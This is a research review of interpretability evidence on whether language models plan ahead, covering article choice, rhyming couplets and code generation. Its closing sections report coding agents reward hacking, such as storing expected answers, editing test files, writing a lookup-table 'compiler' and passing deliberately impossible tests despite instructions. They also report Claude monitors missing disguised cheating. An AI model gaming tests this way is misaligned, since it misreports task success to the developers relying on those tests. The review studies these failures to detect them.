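On the question about keys, the model switched to "is" in 93 per cent of runs and to "1" in 58 per cent. As a control, the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, and the model never wrote "1". The new verb alone therefore can't explain the new number, which suggests the vector changed a representation of the answer. Each model needs its own control, because Hanna and Ameisen found that the larger Qwen3 models tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is".

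The averages are much less impressive than the example. There were only ten test questions for each answer, so one question like the one about keys could account for nearly all of the 9.4 per cent. In the first row, steering changed the verb but not the number, so a changed article or verb is not enough to show that the target has changed.

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, tested whether models rely on stored phrases to choose between "a" and "an". They made 500 artificial word vectors and placed them in sentences for three small models to translate from Chinese into English. They varied only the component that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant. As they moved it towards the vowel side, the models switched from "a" to "an" for most of the invented words. The models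 had never encountered these words, so they can't have memorised an article for them and must apply something more general. But each invented word was already in the prompt, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model selects a target of its own.

Kim and Lee also studied ordinary text, where the noun had not yet appeared. They trained a linear map from the activation just before the article to the final activation one token later, from which the model predicts the noun. In the three small models, the noun was among the map's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. They then used the map to find a matching vowel direction in the earlier activation. Steering along this direction reversed 84 to 90 per cent of articles at the best layers, and about 86 per cent in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The method also worked in French and Italian, though less well.

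These rates come from predictable passages, since Kim and Lee kept only cases where the model's top predictions matched both the article and the next word. Just before a model writes "an", its activations must make "an" likely, and a vowel nearly always follows. The map could also have learned to link these activations with vowels, and then steering would change the article directly. Kim and Lee counted changed articles, and counting changed nouns would help rule this out.

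Hanna and Ameisen's interventions are the best evidence from these tasks that some models represent a particular coming word and use it to choose the word before it. This meets the definition of backward planning, but only across one intermediate word, and the same Qwen3 models showed little backward planning in couplets. A mechanism found in one task also may not be the one used in another. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention components that carry rhyme information contributed little to answering questions, where a different component seemed to matter.

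## Rhyming couplets

A couplet leaves room for a plan that covers six words or more, because the rhyme comes at the end of a line, whereas an article comes just one word before its noun. The researcher supplies the first line, and the model has to write a second line that ends on the same sound. In Hanna and Ameisen's data, Qwen3 14B followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "A love that grows in tender fruit". Qwen3 8B wrote "A love that time cannot undo", which makes sense but doesn't rhyme.

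### Scoring a rhyme

Several studies score rhymes with the CMU Pronouncing Dictionary, which gives the sounds of about 134,000 English words. It transcribes "about" as AH0 B AW1 T, where the 1 marks the stressed vowel. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) counts words as rhymes if they match from the stressed vowel to the end, so "about" rhymes with "out" because both end in AW1 T.

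This kind of rule accepts rhymes with different spellings, such as "root" and "fruit". It is less reliable for rhymes that span two words. In the most studied couplet, "grab it" rhymes with "rabbit". A rule that looks only at the last word of each line would compare "it" with "rabbit", find different stressed vowels and reject the pair. The rule also fails on words missing from the dictionary. Maar and colleagues instead compiled word lists for ten rhyme families, such as -ight and -ing, but a list can also leave out valid rhymes.

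Missed rhymes matter less when a researcher pushes the model towards a new rhyme. Few lines will end on that sound by accident, so a large increase in such lines is convincing even if the rhyme-checking rule misses some. If the researcher pushes the model towards one exact word, the check only has to compare that word with the last word of the line.

### The carrot and the rabbit

Lindsey and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They expected the model to improvise, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the second line to favour "rabbit". They built a copy of the model with transcoder features in place of its MLPs, and traced backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that contributed to it. An important group of these features was active at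 the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

In this trace, features at the word "it" activate features for the sounds "eet", "it" and "et". These sound features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features later help produce "rabbit" at the end of the line. Haiku therefore seems to represent more than one possible target at the line break.

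A trace through a copy gives only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers also intervened on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, which is evidence of backward planning. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had strengthened features that are active before phrases such as "like a", and suppressing them removed the comparison.

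The researchers then tried to make the model end the line on an unrelated word. They took a feature for "green" from another poem and added it at a single token, trying different tokens in turn, while suppressing "rabbit" and "habit". This affected the last word only when they did it at the line break. If adding the feature had simply forced out the word "green", it should have worked best just before the last word.

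To test how general this was, they injected "green" and "rabbit" into a random sample of 25 poems and let Haiku write the whole second line. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which leads up to "green" naturally but abandons the rhyme. In a poem about a bot named Claude, it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the last word. One of the "rabbit" injections produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare", so the feature seems to represent the idea of a rabbit as well as the word.

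The 70 per cent figure measures how often Haiku follows a target that researchers have inserted, not how often it forms one unprompted. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the relevant features, or Haiku may have improvised. In its summary for general readers, Anthropic writes less cautiously that Claude will plan "many words ahead". That fairly describes the carrot poem, but the evidence doesn't show that Claude does this in every poem, let alone in other kinds of writing. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights.

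### The last word or the line break

Most follow-up studies use open models and test where in the first line an intervention can change the rhyme. Maar and colleagues tested the same 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 models as in their article task. They formed 20 pairs of rhyme families and steered the models from one family in each pair to the other. For each pair, they sampled 50 continuations of each of 20 first lines, which gave 1,000 couplets.

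Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. When steered, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they produced the correct rhyme without steering. The clear exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhyme poorly anyway. Maar and colleagues interpret this as evidence of forward planning in all 23 models.

However, the last word of the first line also sets the rhyme. If a researcher changed "brick" to "pain" in the text, the next line would probably rhyme with "pain" whether the model planned or improvised. Making the activations at "brick" resemble those at "pain" may have the same effect. The model could write most of the second line without using the rhyme, then attend to the altered activations when it chooses the last word.

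The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information there must have come from an earlier position. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui got a similar result using activation patching. In the couplet about a sudden sense of fright, they patched in activations from a matching line ending in "fear", and the second line became "and hoped that someone would appear".

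The following table shows how often the second line took on the other prompt's rhyme when Ma and Rui patched every layer at one position. Each figure comes from 100 lines.

| Model | Patch at the last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |

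Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models tested in which patching the line break clearly changed the rhyme. Patching one layer at a time showed that the last word had a strong effect in the early layers, but this effect fell sharply around layer 30 of 62. The effect of the line break rose at the same point and reached 63 per cent at layer 33. In this model, attention appears to copy the rhyme information from the last word to the line break, and later computations read it from there.

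The 63 per cent figure is imprecise because it comes from only five pairs of prompts. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 per cent, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average runs from 48 to 78 per cent. But the same pattern appeared when Ma and Rui used steering with a larger set of prompts. The success rate at the line break was then 85 to 95 per cent across layers 30 to 40.

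Ma and Rui also identified the components that do the copying. Each layer's attention is split into many heads, each of which moves its own information between positions. They ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly they attended from the line break to the last word. Patching one head at a time had no measurable effect, but patching the top five together produced the other rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

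In a stricter test, they changed only the activations at the last word, recorded how this altered the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. This produced the other rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, 90 per cent of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best layer. Random sets of five heads had no effect. The five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, therefore seem to carry most of the rhyme information that reaches the line break.

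In the largest model of each family, their probe at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word better than their probe at the first word of the second line. In Gemma 3, the difference in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1B model to 0.38 in the 27B model. The control on ordinary text, described earlier, suggests that this is not a general property of line breaks or of text. But patching the line break changed almost nothing in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. These models may pick up the sound at the line break only because attention there happens to favour the previous word, and not use it later.

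### A planning site that was next to the rhyme

Jacopin's *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* at first seemed to find the Haiku result in two much smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. It uses "prolepsis" for a decision that a model makes early and does not reverse. In one example, the third line of a poem is "She wandered in the dark about", and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed features for the -out rhymes in Gemma and added a feature for "around" at each position in turn. The probability of "around" was about 0.00000005 when the feature was added at any position except the last, where it rose to 0.457.

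The original version called this last position a planning site, by analogy with the line break in Haiku. But the prompt already contains nearly all of the fourth line, so the last position comes directly before the rhyme word. A July 2026 correction acknowledges this and adds that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in either model. The intervention therefore works only at the last position, as one would expect if the model chooses the rhyme word when it gets there.

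The example is also far from typical. Jacopin tested 136 combinations of prompt and new rhyme family in Gemma. The effect peaked at the last position in 95 of them (70 per cent), but the injected word reached a probability of 10 per cent in only nine. In 98 combinations, the word's probability stayed below one in a million, so a peak in the right place can still be too small to affect what the model writes.

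Jacopin also reports that six standard methods, including steering with average differences and activation patching, failed to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. Jacopin identifies two likely reasons. The tests counted a success only if the new word became the model's most probable choice, and the methods added the new rhyme without suppressing the old one. The position of the intervention may also matter, because Jacopin applied these methods just before the rhyme word, whereas Maar and colleagues and Ma and Rui changed rhymes by intervening at the end of the first line. The six failures therefore don't show that simpler tools can't detect or change a planned rhyme.

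In Jacopin's later stress test, four small models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, wrote the whole line. The test used six sets of transcoders. Adding a word's feature at the line break made that word the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, so the intervention was clearly strong enough to affect the output, but the rhyme six words later did not change. Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme, which needs no transcoder. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. Missing transcoder features are therefore unlikely to explain the negative result, at least in models of this size.

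### Looking back near the end of the line

If most open models don't use the line break, they need another way to rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen traced how Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters do it. To keep the models from completing couplets from memory, they had Qwen3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as friendship and urban life. For each model, they traced up to 100 couplets that it had rhymed successfully.

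In one couplet, the first line ends in "stayed" and Qwen3 14B continues with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The model shows little sign of planning as it writes the first half of this line. Then it activates features that tend to be active a few tokens before a line of verse ends. These features direct attention back to the end of the first line, where features for the sound *-ayed* are active, and attention copies that sound into the second line. The copied sound raises the probability of rhyming words until the model writes "laid".

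Interventions support this account. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the near-end features three tokens into the second line, models above 0.6B produced a rhyme more than two words early. Some kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the same features were suppressed, these models rhymed less than 20 per cent of the time on a test that used only couplets they had previously rhymed.

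Other models have similar components. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) identifies an attention head in Llama 3.2 that attends from the final token to the word that needs a rhyme, and appears to transfer information about that word's sound. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the last word and the line break throughout the second line, but usually make a significant difference only towards its end. In four couplets, replacing only these two heads' outputs with their outputs under steering reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of steering's effect on the next word.

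The last word of the first line has a role even where the line break matters. Maar and colleagues prevented Gemma 3 27B from attending to the last word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked only one, but could no longer rhyme well when they blocked both. The measure of backward planning was highest when both were available. Lindsey and colleagues did not analyse the last word of the first line in Haiku, so it may have a role there too.

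This look-back mechanism can satisfy a loose definition of forward planning, because activations at an earlier position cause the later rhyme. But the sound *-ayed* is already in the prompt, so a model can follow the rhyme constraint by copying the sound at the last moment, without having selected a particular word in advance.

### A sound or an exact word

Nainani and colleagues looked for exact words. They gave Gemma 2 2B the carrot line, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". They ran their search and suppression test, described earlier, at each step of the line. No set of features both pointed to a later word and affected the words leading up to it, so they classed the line as improvised.

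Nainani and colleagues then examined about 26,000 features that contributed to the choice of "habit". One group was active on sounds such as "t" and "et", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the final step. Their working hypothesis is that the sound and the theme combined at the end of the line to favour "habit", which is what Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find in Haiku.

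This careful analysis of one poem can't rule out every kind of planning. The search accepts a feature only if the later word is among the tokens that the feature most directly promotes. A feature for the sound "et" might promote a dozen word fragments instead, and the search would miss it even if it influenced the whole line. The comparison with Haiku is still useful because both studies looked for exact words in the same poem and reached opposite results.

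Maar and colleagues tested whether two of the larger models plan exact words. They gave each model the first line "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", which could lead to either "light" or "night", and steered at the line break towards one of them. Because both words belong to the same rhyme family, a representation of the sound alone could not separate them. Across 500 samples, steering changed the probability of a word by at most 20 per cent in Gemma 2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma 3 27B. These effects are weaker than those of steering between rhyme families. The researchers suggest that planning for exact words may emerge only in larger models.

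Gemma 2 9B has a feature that is active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line with that rhyme. It is usually inactive at the end of the second line, when no further rhyme is due. Llama 3.1 8B has a feature for the same rhyme, but it is not active at line breaks, and steering at line breaks doesn't work. Both features represent a family of rhyming words, while Haiku's "rabbit" and "habit" features represent particular words within a family.

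Hanna and Ameisen found features for exact words in some Qwen3 couplets, but these become active only shortly before the word. For example, a feature for "night" may be active before the model writes "in the night". The researchers amplified such features while the models continued sentences from children's stories. Amplifying the "night" feature changed "She saw a cat and started to follow it" to "She saw a cat in the night", and amplifying a "dream" feature led to phrases such as "recurring dream". Even in Qwen3 14B, only about 10 per cent of outputs contained the word, made sense and adapted the preceding words to fit it. These features seem to help the model write short phrases, but there is only weak evidence that they do more.

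### Does the line lead up to its rhyme?

Maar and colleagues devised a regeneration test for backward planning. They take a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", which follows a line ending in "brick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then ask the model to supply a new last word. The model has no rhyme to follow, so if it still tends to produce a word in the -ick family, the rest of the line must make such words more likely.

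The score has to be compared with chance, because some families contain very common words:

regeneration rate = share of new last words in the family that the deleted first line called for

chance level = average share of new last words in each of the other families

All the models scored above chance. In the same test on lines written under steering, most also produced the new rhyme family at close to the normal rate. Steering must therefore have changed both the final word and the body of the line, in a way that favoured the new rhyme.

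Shared subject matter is another possible explanation. A first line about the moon may end in "bright", and a second line on the same subject may end in "night" even if the model ignores the rhyme. The chance level doesn't correct for this. The steered lines are better evidence, because the first line and its subject stay the same while the rhyme changes. But the steering vector is an average over lines that end in particular words, so it may also carry some of their subject matter.

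The test also can't show how early the preparation begins, because it deletes only one word. In "enduring every trick", the word "every" may do most to prepare for "trick". A model would pass even if it first used the rhyme two words before the end and chose a phrase to fit it. Maar and colleagues also measured when steering first changed the most probable next word. These measures differed much less between model sizes than their other measures did.

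Hanna and Ameisen tested backward planning differently. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its sound and amplified the features for another. Qwen3 8B and 14B then used the new rhyme in the next line about 40 per cent of the time, a respectable rate for models that normally rhyme at most 60 per cent of couplets. This is their evidence for forward planning.

They then removed the last word from the steered line and from the original line, and had the model complete both while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the words in the steered line had been chosen to suit the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from that line than from the original, but the success rates were about the same. Steering had changed the words leading up to the rhyme, and in the larger models it changed them more than random sampling did, but the new words did not make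 the new rhyme easier to reach.

The difference between these tests may explain part of the disagreement. Maar and colleagues remove the first line, so the second line is the only remaining clue to the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen keep the first line and the steering, so the look-back mechanism can still supply the new sound just before the last word. It may do this about equally well for either line, which would hide a modest advantage of the steered one. Hanna and Ameisen's results for the 8B and 14B models did lean slightly towards backward planning.

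### Which disagreements remain

The table below sets out the findings for four models that show the range of results.

| Model | Does the last word of line one affect the rhyme? | Does the line break affect it? | Does the model represent an exact word early? | Does the second line lead up to the rhyme? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | Yes | Hardly | Rarely, and shortly before the word | Disputed |
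| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | No | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | Yes | To some extent | Yes, by the regeneration test |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Not tested | Yes | Yes, in about half of the poems | Yes, in the poems tested |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from definitions. Maar and colleagues describe planning as a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters upwards, while Nainani and colleagues find none when Gemma 2 2B completes the carrot couplet, though they do find it in some of the code the same model writes. For couplets, however, Maar and colleagues test for a family of rhymes and accept an intervention at the last word of the first line as evidence, whereas Nainani and colleagues test for one exact word. A small model that carries a sound forward and chooses the word at the end could fit both results. On the stricter definition, which requires a specific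 later output that the prompt doesn't already contain, changing the rhyme at the last word of the first line is not enough to establish a target.

Differences in tools explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders miss some features, which weakens negative results such as the one for "habit". But steering, patching and transcoders all indicate that the line break has little effect on the rhyme in most open models. The biggest distortion came from the choice of position, when Jacopin's prompts placed the supposed planning site next to the rhyme word.

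Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since Gemma 2 9B uses the line break and Llama 3.1 70B does not. Tokenization alone doesn't explain them either. Only Gemma models show a strong effect, and they split the comma and the line break into two tokens, while Qwen3 and Llama 3 join them into one. But Gemma 3 12B also splits them, and patching its line break never changed the rhyme. Ma and Rui leave open whether the cause lies in the architecture or the training of Gemma 3 27B.

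The evidence on backward planning in Qwen3 still conflicts. Maar and colleagues found that these models' lines favour the intended rhyme, but Hanna and Ameisen found that steered lines suit the new rhyme no better than the original lines do. Running both tests on the same couplets would show whether the tests or the couplets account for the difference. Deleting the last three or four words instead of one would also help, because a line that prepares for its rhyme only in the final phrase would then score much closer to chance.

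Haiku is still the only model for which there is good evidence that an exact word at the line break shapes most of the following line. This may be because Haiku is more capable than the open models in these studies, or because Anthropic's transcoder detects features that other tools miss. Ma and Rui's patching test needs no transcoder and could help distinguish between these explanations, but only Anthropic can run it on Haiku.

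## Programs checked by unit tests

A model writing a program often has to commit to an approach before it writes the code that completes it. To sort exam results by mark in Python, for example, it has to start the `key` argument several tokens before it writes the index of the mark. Programs are also easy to score, because a researcher can run them.

### What a test suite verifies

A unit test runs code on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. Nainani and colleagues used MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a collection of 974 short Python tasks, each with a description and a few tests. One task is to sort a list of school subjects by mark. In its first test, English has 88, Science 90, Maths 97 and Social sciences 82, so a correct function returns Social sciences, English, Science and Maths in that order.

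Passing unit tests shows that a function gave the expected results on the tested inputs. It might still fail on others, and a function that merely stored the expected answers would pass too. Passing also doesn't show which program the model planned, since it could pass by using Python's built-in sorting function or by writing its own sorting loop. If a researcher suppresses a planned token and the model writes another correct solution, the tests won't detect the change.

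Tests can also reject correct programs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found nine problems out of 154 in which the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs or broke the problem's own rules.

### Searching code for planned tokens

Nainani and colleagues applied their suppression test to the first 60 MBPP tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B solved. The model has 26 layers with about 16,000 features each, so a 100-token text gives more than 40 million combinations of layer, feature and position. Because testing each one would take far too long, the researchers narrowed the search in stages.

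They began with circuit discovery, which finds the features that matter for the next token. Suppose the model is about to write a comma. The effect of removing a feature is roughly

estimated effect = slope × (0 − a)

where *a* is the feature's current strength and the slope measures how quickly the comma's probability changes with *a*. The researchers averaged the slope over ten points between zero and *a*, because one slope can mislead if the relationship is curved. They then added features in order of effect until the set recovered at least 60 per cent of the model's original prediction with all other features at zero. This set is the circuit.

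The next stage, future-token encoding, applies the logit lens to the direction of each feature in the circuit and keeps the feature if a later token of the finished program is among the top results. The researchers grouped features that pointed to the same token, and a typical group had about 50 features.

They then ran each group through the suppression test described earlier to check for what they call precursor influence, meaning that suppression changes the next token, changes a token on the way to the target, and removes the target. For groups that passed, they searched backwards through the text for the earliest feature whose suppression still removed the target.

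### What the altered programs did

In the sorting task, the model wrote `return sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`. Python counts from zero, so `x[1]` is the second item in each pair, the mark. When the model was about to write the comma, features at "sorted" already pointed to the "1". With those features suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead, giving `return sorted(marks)`. This is valid Python, but it sorts by subject name, so it puts English first and fails the test.

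The result is consistent with a plan to write "1", but it also has a simpler explanation. Once the model closes the bracket, there is no place left for a "1", so a single change satisfies all three conditions. A feature that represented only "sort by something other than the first item" could have had the same effect. A better test would take activations from a matched task, such as sorting by the third item, and check whether they make the model write `x[2]`.

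The second example concerns tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The model used the correct formula, `(n * (n + 1) * (n + 2)) // 6`. Before it wrote the opening bracket, some features already pointed to the "2". When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote `tetrahedral_number(n-1) + 1` instead. For *n* = 5, this program returns 5 rather than 35, so it fails too.

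The earliest-moment search traced this plan to the word "find" in "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", which is too early. The activation at "find" depends only on that word and the ones before it, and "tetrahedral" comes later, so the feature cannot represent part of the tetrahedral formula. It probably matched by accident, and suppressing it disturbed the program in some other way. Later features may still have represented the "2". The paper gives the suppressed token as "2" in the main text but "1" in the appendix. The appendix is probably wrong, since the altered program contains "1" twice.

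In a third task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, and it began with `digits.sort()`. Suppressing features for "sort" made the model write a complete and sensible program that returned the largest digit, 3, instead of 321. This is better evidence of a changed approach than a prematurely closed bracket, although "sort" was only two tokens from the first token that changed.

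All three altered programs failed their tests, so the suppressed features mattered for solving the tasks, but a failure alone doesn't show that the model had planned.

### Unclear cases and the base model

Many interventions gave no usable result. In the digits task, some features pointed to a later minus sign, but suppressing them made the model write rows of stray quotation marks. In the tetrahedral task, suppressing features for an opening bracket made the model repeat "the". Nainani and colleagues put both cases in their "can't say" category. The bracket case would have belonged there anyway, because the bracket was already in the prompt.

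The pipeline classed 13 of the 60 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave neither label to the other 36. Planning accounts for 54 per cent of the labelled tasks but 22 per cent of all tasks. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, so one label for a whole task is fairly crude.

The researchers then gave the 24 labelled tasks to the base version of the model, which had no instruction tuning. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only seven of the 13 planning tasks. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 tasks, the chance of all six being planning tasks would have been about 1 in 80. But the planning tasks may simply be harder, and the comparison covers only tasks that the instruction-tuned version could solve.

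In the tetrahedral task, the base model had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, and it wrote the wrong formula, 1 + 2(*n* − 1). Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. The base model also failed the digits task, where its features pointed to "max" and it never sorted the digits. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning improves the choice between plans but does not create planning. The tetrahedral result supports this because suppressing one group of features fixed the program, but two examples can't establish a general rule.

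### Forecasting whether an agent's code will pass

In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) studied longer programming work done by coding agents, which are language models that run in a loop, reading files, editing code and running tests. They ran agents based on two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,231 tasks from real software projects, taken from the benchmarks SWE-Bench-Verified and SWE-Bench-Pro. With up to ten attempts per task, they produced 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps.

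They evaluated the program after each edit and trained linear probes to predict four of its properties from the agent's activations. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the best layer's AUC on Verified, then on Pro.

| Property of the current program | Laguna-XS.2 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
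|---|---|---|
| It parses or compiles | 0.57, 0.78 | 0.59, 0.74 |
| It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.83, 0.83 |
| Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71, 0.72 | 0.81, 0.84 |
| It breaks a test that passed at the start | 0.68, 0.75 | 0.72, 0.79 |

The middle layers usually gave the best results. But on Pro, a probe on Laguna's first layer already reached 0.76 for predicting whether the program compiles. Pro contains several programming languages, so this probe may partly detect the language rather than errors in the code.

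The AUC of 0.83 is for predicting whether the current program passes the tests. To look for plans, Silva and colleagues trained separate probes to predict the program's properties up to 50 steps later. For Laguna, the AUC for passing the tests fell from about 0.77 to 0.55 at 25 steps and 0.52 at 50 steps on Verified, and from about 0.82 to 0.65 and then 0.60 on Pro. The researchers call the distance over which a forecast works the latent programming horizon, and put it at roughly 25 steps.

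These forecasts are easier than they sound because the program often doesn't change. The median run contained only two edits, and each label stays the same until the next edit. If the program is still the same 25 steps later, a probe that reads the current state will also predict the future one. The longer runs used for the 50-step forecasts probably contained more edits, but the published scores don't separate cases where the property changed from cases where it stayed the same.

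### Could the difficulty of the task explain the forecast?

An agent usually succeeds on easy tasks and fails on hard ones, whatever it plans. Suppose half of the tasks are easy, with 90 per cent of attempts passing, and half are hard, with 10 per cent passing. A probe that detects only whether a task is easy will rank attempts with an AUC of

0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.90

The first term covers pairs in which the passing attempt comes from an easy task and the failing one from a hard task. The second covers pairs of equal difficulty, on which the probe performs at chance. This probe scores well above 0.83 without any information about the program. Difficulty also stays constant during a run, so it could explain why the forecasts on Pro level off at 0.60 instead of falling to 0.5.

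Silva and colleagues included two controls. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 0.50, which shows that the real labels were related to the activations. The team also kept all attempts at a task in the same part of the data, so a probe could not score well by memorising which tasks the agent solved. Neither control rules out the possibility that the probe detects task difficulty, because a probe can learn to recognise hard tasks it has not seen.

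Silva and colleagues also tested the probes on the benchmark they had not used for training. The probes for full and partial correctness still had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.78 at the best layers, which they take as further evidence that the agents represent the program. But *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) found that correctness probes transferred between two other benchmarks largely by identifying problems on which the model tended to fail. The probes were much worse at ranking different programs for the same problem.

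Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether a small Qwen3 model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its unit tests, before the model wrote any code. Using activations at the last prompt token for 444 tasks, the probe reached an AUC of 0.88. Prompt length alone gave 0.66, and the probe still reached 0.84 after Di Cicco removed the linear effect of length from the activations. The probe therefore used more than length, but it could still have relied on other signs of difficulty.

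Comparing attempts at the same task removes this problem because the difficulty is equal. Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, did this with six diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly masked text. Probes separated passing from failing attempts with peak AUCs of about 0.68 to 0.82. In one model, a probe also reached 0.67 on programs that differed by a small edit, such as `<=` in place of `<`. Activations can therefore carry information about whether a program is correct, beyond how difficult the task is, although these probes classified completed attempts rather than predicting future edits.

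Steering gave little evidence that this information could improve the code. The model solved 15 of 30 tasks without steering, 14 when Miglani and colleagues steered it towards passing, and 5 when they steered it towards failing.

Silva and colleagues have up to ten attempts at each task, so they could compare attempts in the same way. Comparing only attempts whose labels match now but differ later would also remove the effect of unchanged programs. Until someone does this, the 25-step horizon is evidence that an agent's eventual success is partly predictable, but not that the agent represents a particular future program.

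### When passing the tests becomes the aim

Developers often use test results as the reward when they train coding models. A model may then learn to pass the tests without solving the task, which researchers call reward hacking. It can store the expected answers, edit the test file or redefine equality so that every comparison succeeds. A model that aims to solve the task and one that aims to pass the tests may write the same program when the task is easy to solve. To tell the two models apart from outside, researchers need tasks where the two aims lead to different outputs.

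Held-out tests are one way to create that difference. The researcher shows the model some tests and keeps the rest back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

on 30 tasks, from a program that reads data files to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that simply looked up the test inputs in a table.

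An honest programmer can write features that work separately and fail together, yet Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking. Weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if lack of skill caused part of the gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) more cautiously says that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish reward hacking.

Gabor and colleagues compared held-out results with other evidence, including human review of suspicious programs. The table gives their results for Anthropic's Claude Code, running the 2025 model Claude Sonnet 4, on the 145 problems with sound tests. A heuristic here is a partial method that happens to pass many tests, such as returning 0 for every large input.

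| Type of program | Passed all tests | Passed only the visible tests | Failed a visible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 |
| Heuristic | 3 | 3 | 24 |
| Stored answers | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Six programs passed the visible tests but failed the held-out ones. Only one of the six had stored answers, and two were honest attempts. The other two programs with stored answers failed even the visible tests. The held-out tests therefore gave false alarms and missed failed attempts to cheat.

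Tests that no correct program can pass separate the aims more cleanly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered tests so that they contradicted the task description. In one task, the correct answer for a certain input is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program can therefore pass only by violating the description. The researchers told models to follow the description and to stop and report faulty tests. GPT-5 still passed 76 per cent of the altered tasks from real software projects, but only 2.9 per cent of those from programming contests.

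A pass on an impossible test shows what the model did, but not necessarily that it has a stable aim. On contest tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92 per cent under a looser prompt to 1 per cent under the strictest one. The loosest prompt told models to follow the description and to pass all the tests, so a model could have taken the tests as part of what the user wanted.

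Researchers who alter a test to contradict the task description know where the conflict is, but developers may not know which of their ordinary tests are faulty. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system that translates a task description into Lean, a proof assistant, and tries to prove that a test conflicts with the description. The system was run six times on each of 349 tasks with a known conflict, and it detected the conflict in 1,301 of the 2,094 attempts.

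### Detecting reward hacking from activations

Zhong and colleagues also had two Claude models read transcripts of successful cheating. The models caught 86 to 89 per cent of cases in the contest tasks, but only 42 to 65 per cent in the larger software tasks. In one missed case, an agent had justified violating the task as backward compatibility. Activations might help a developer detect cheating that a plausible explanation hides.

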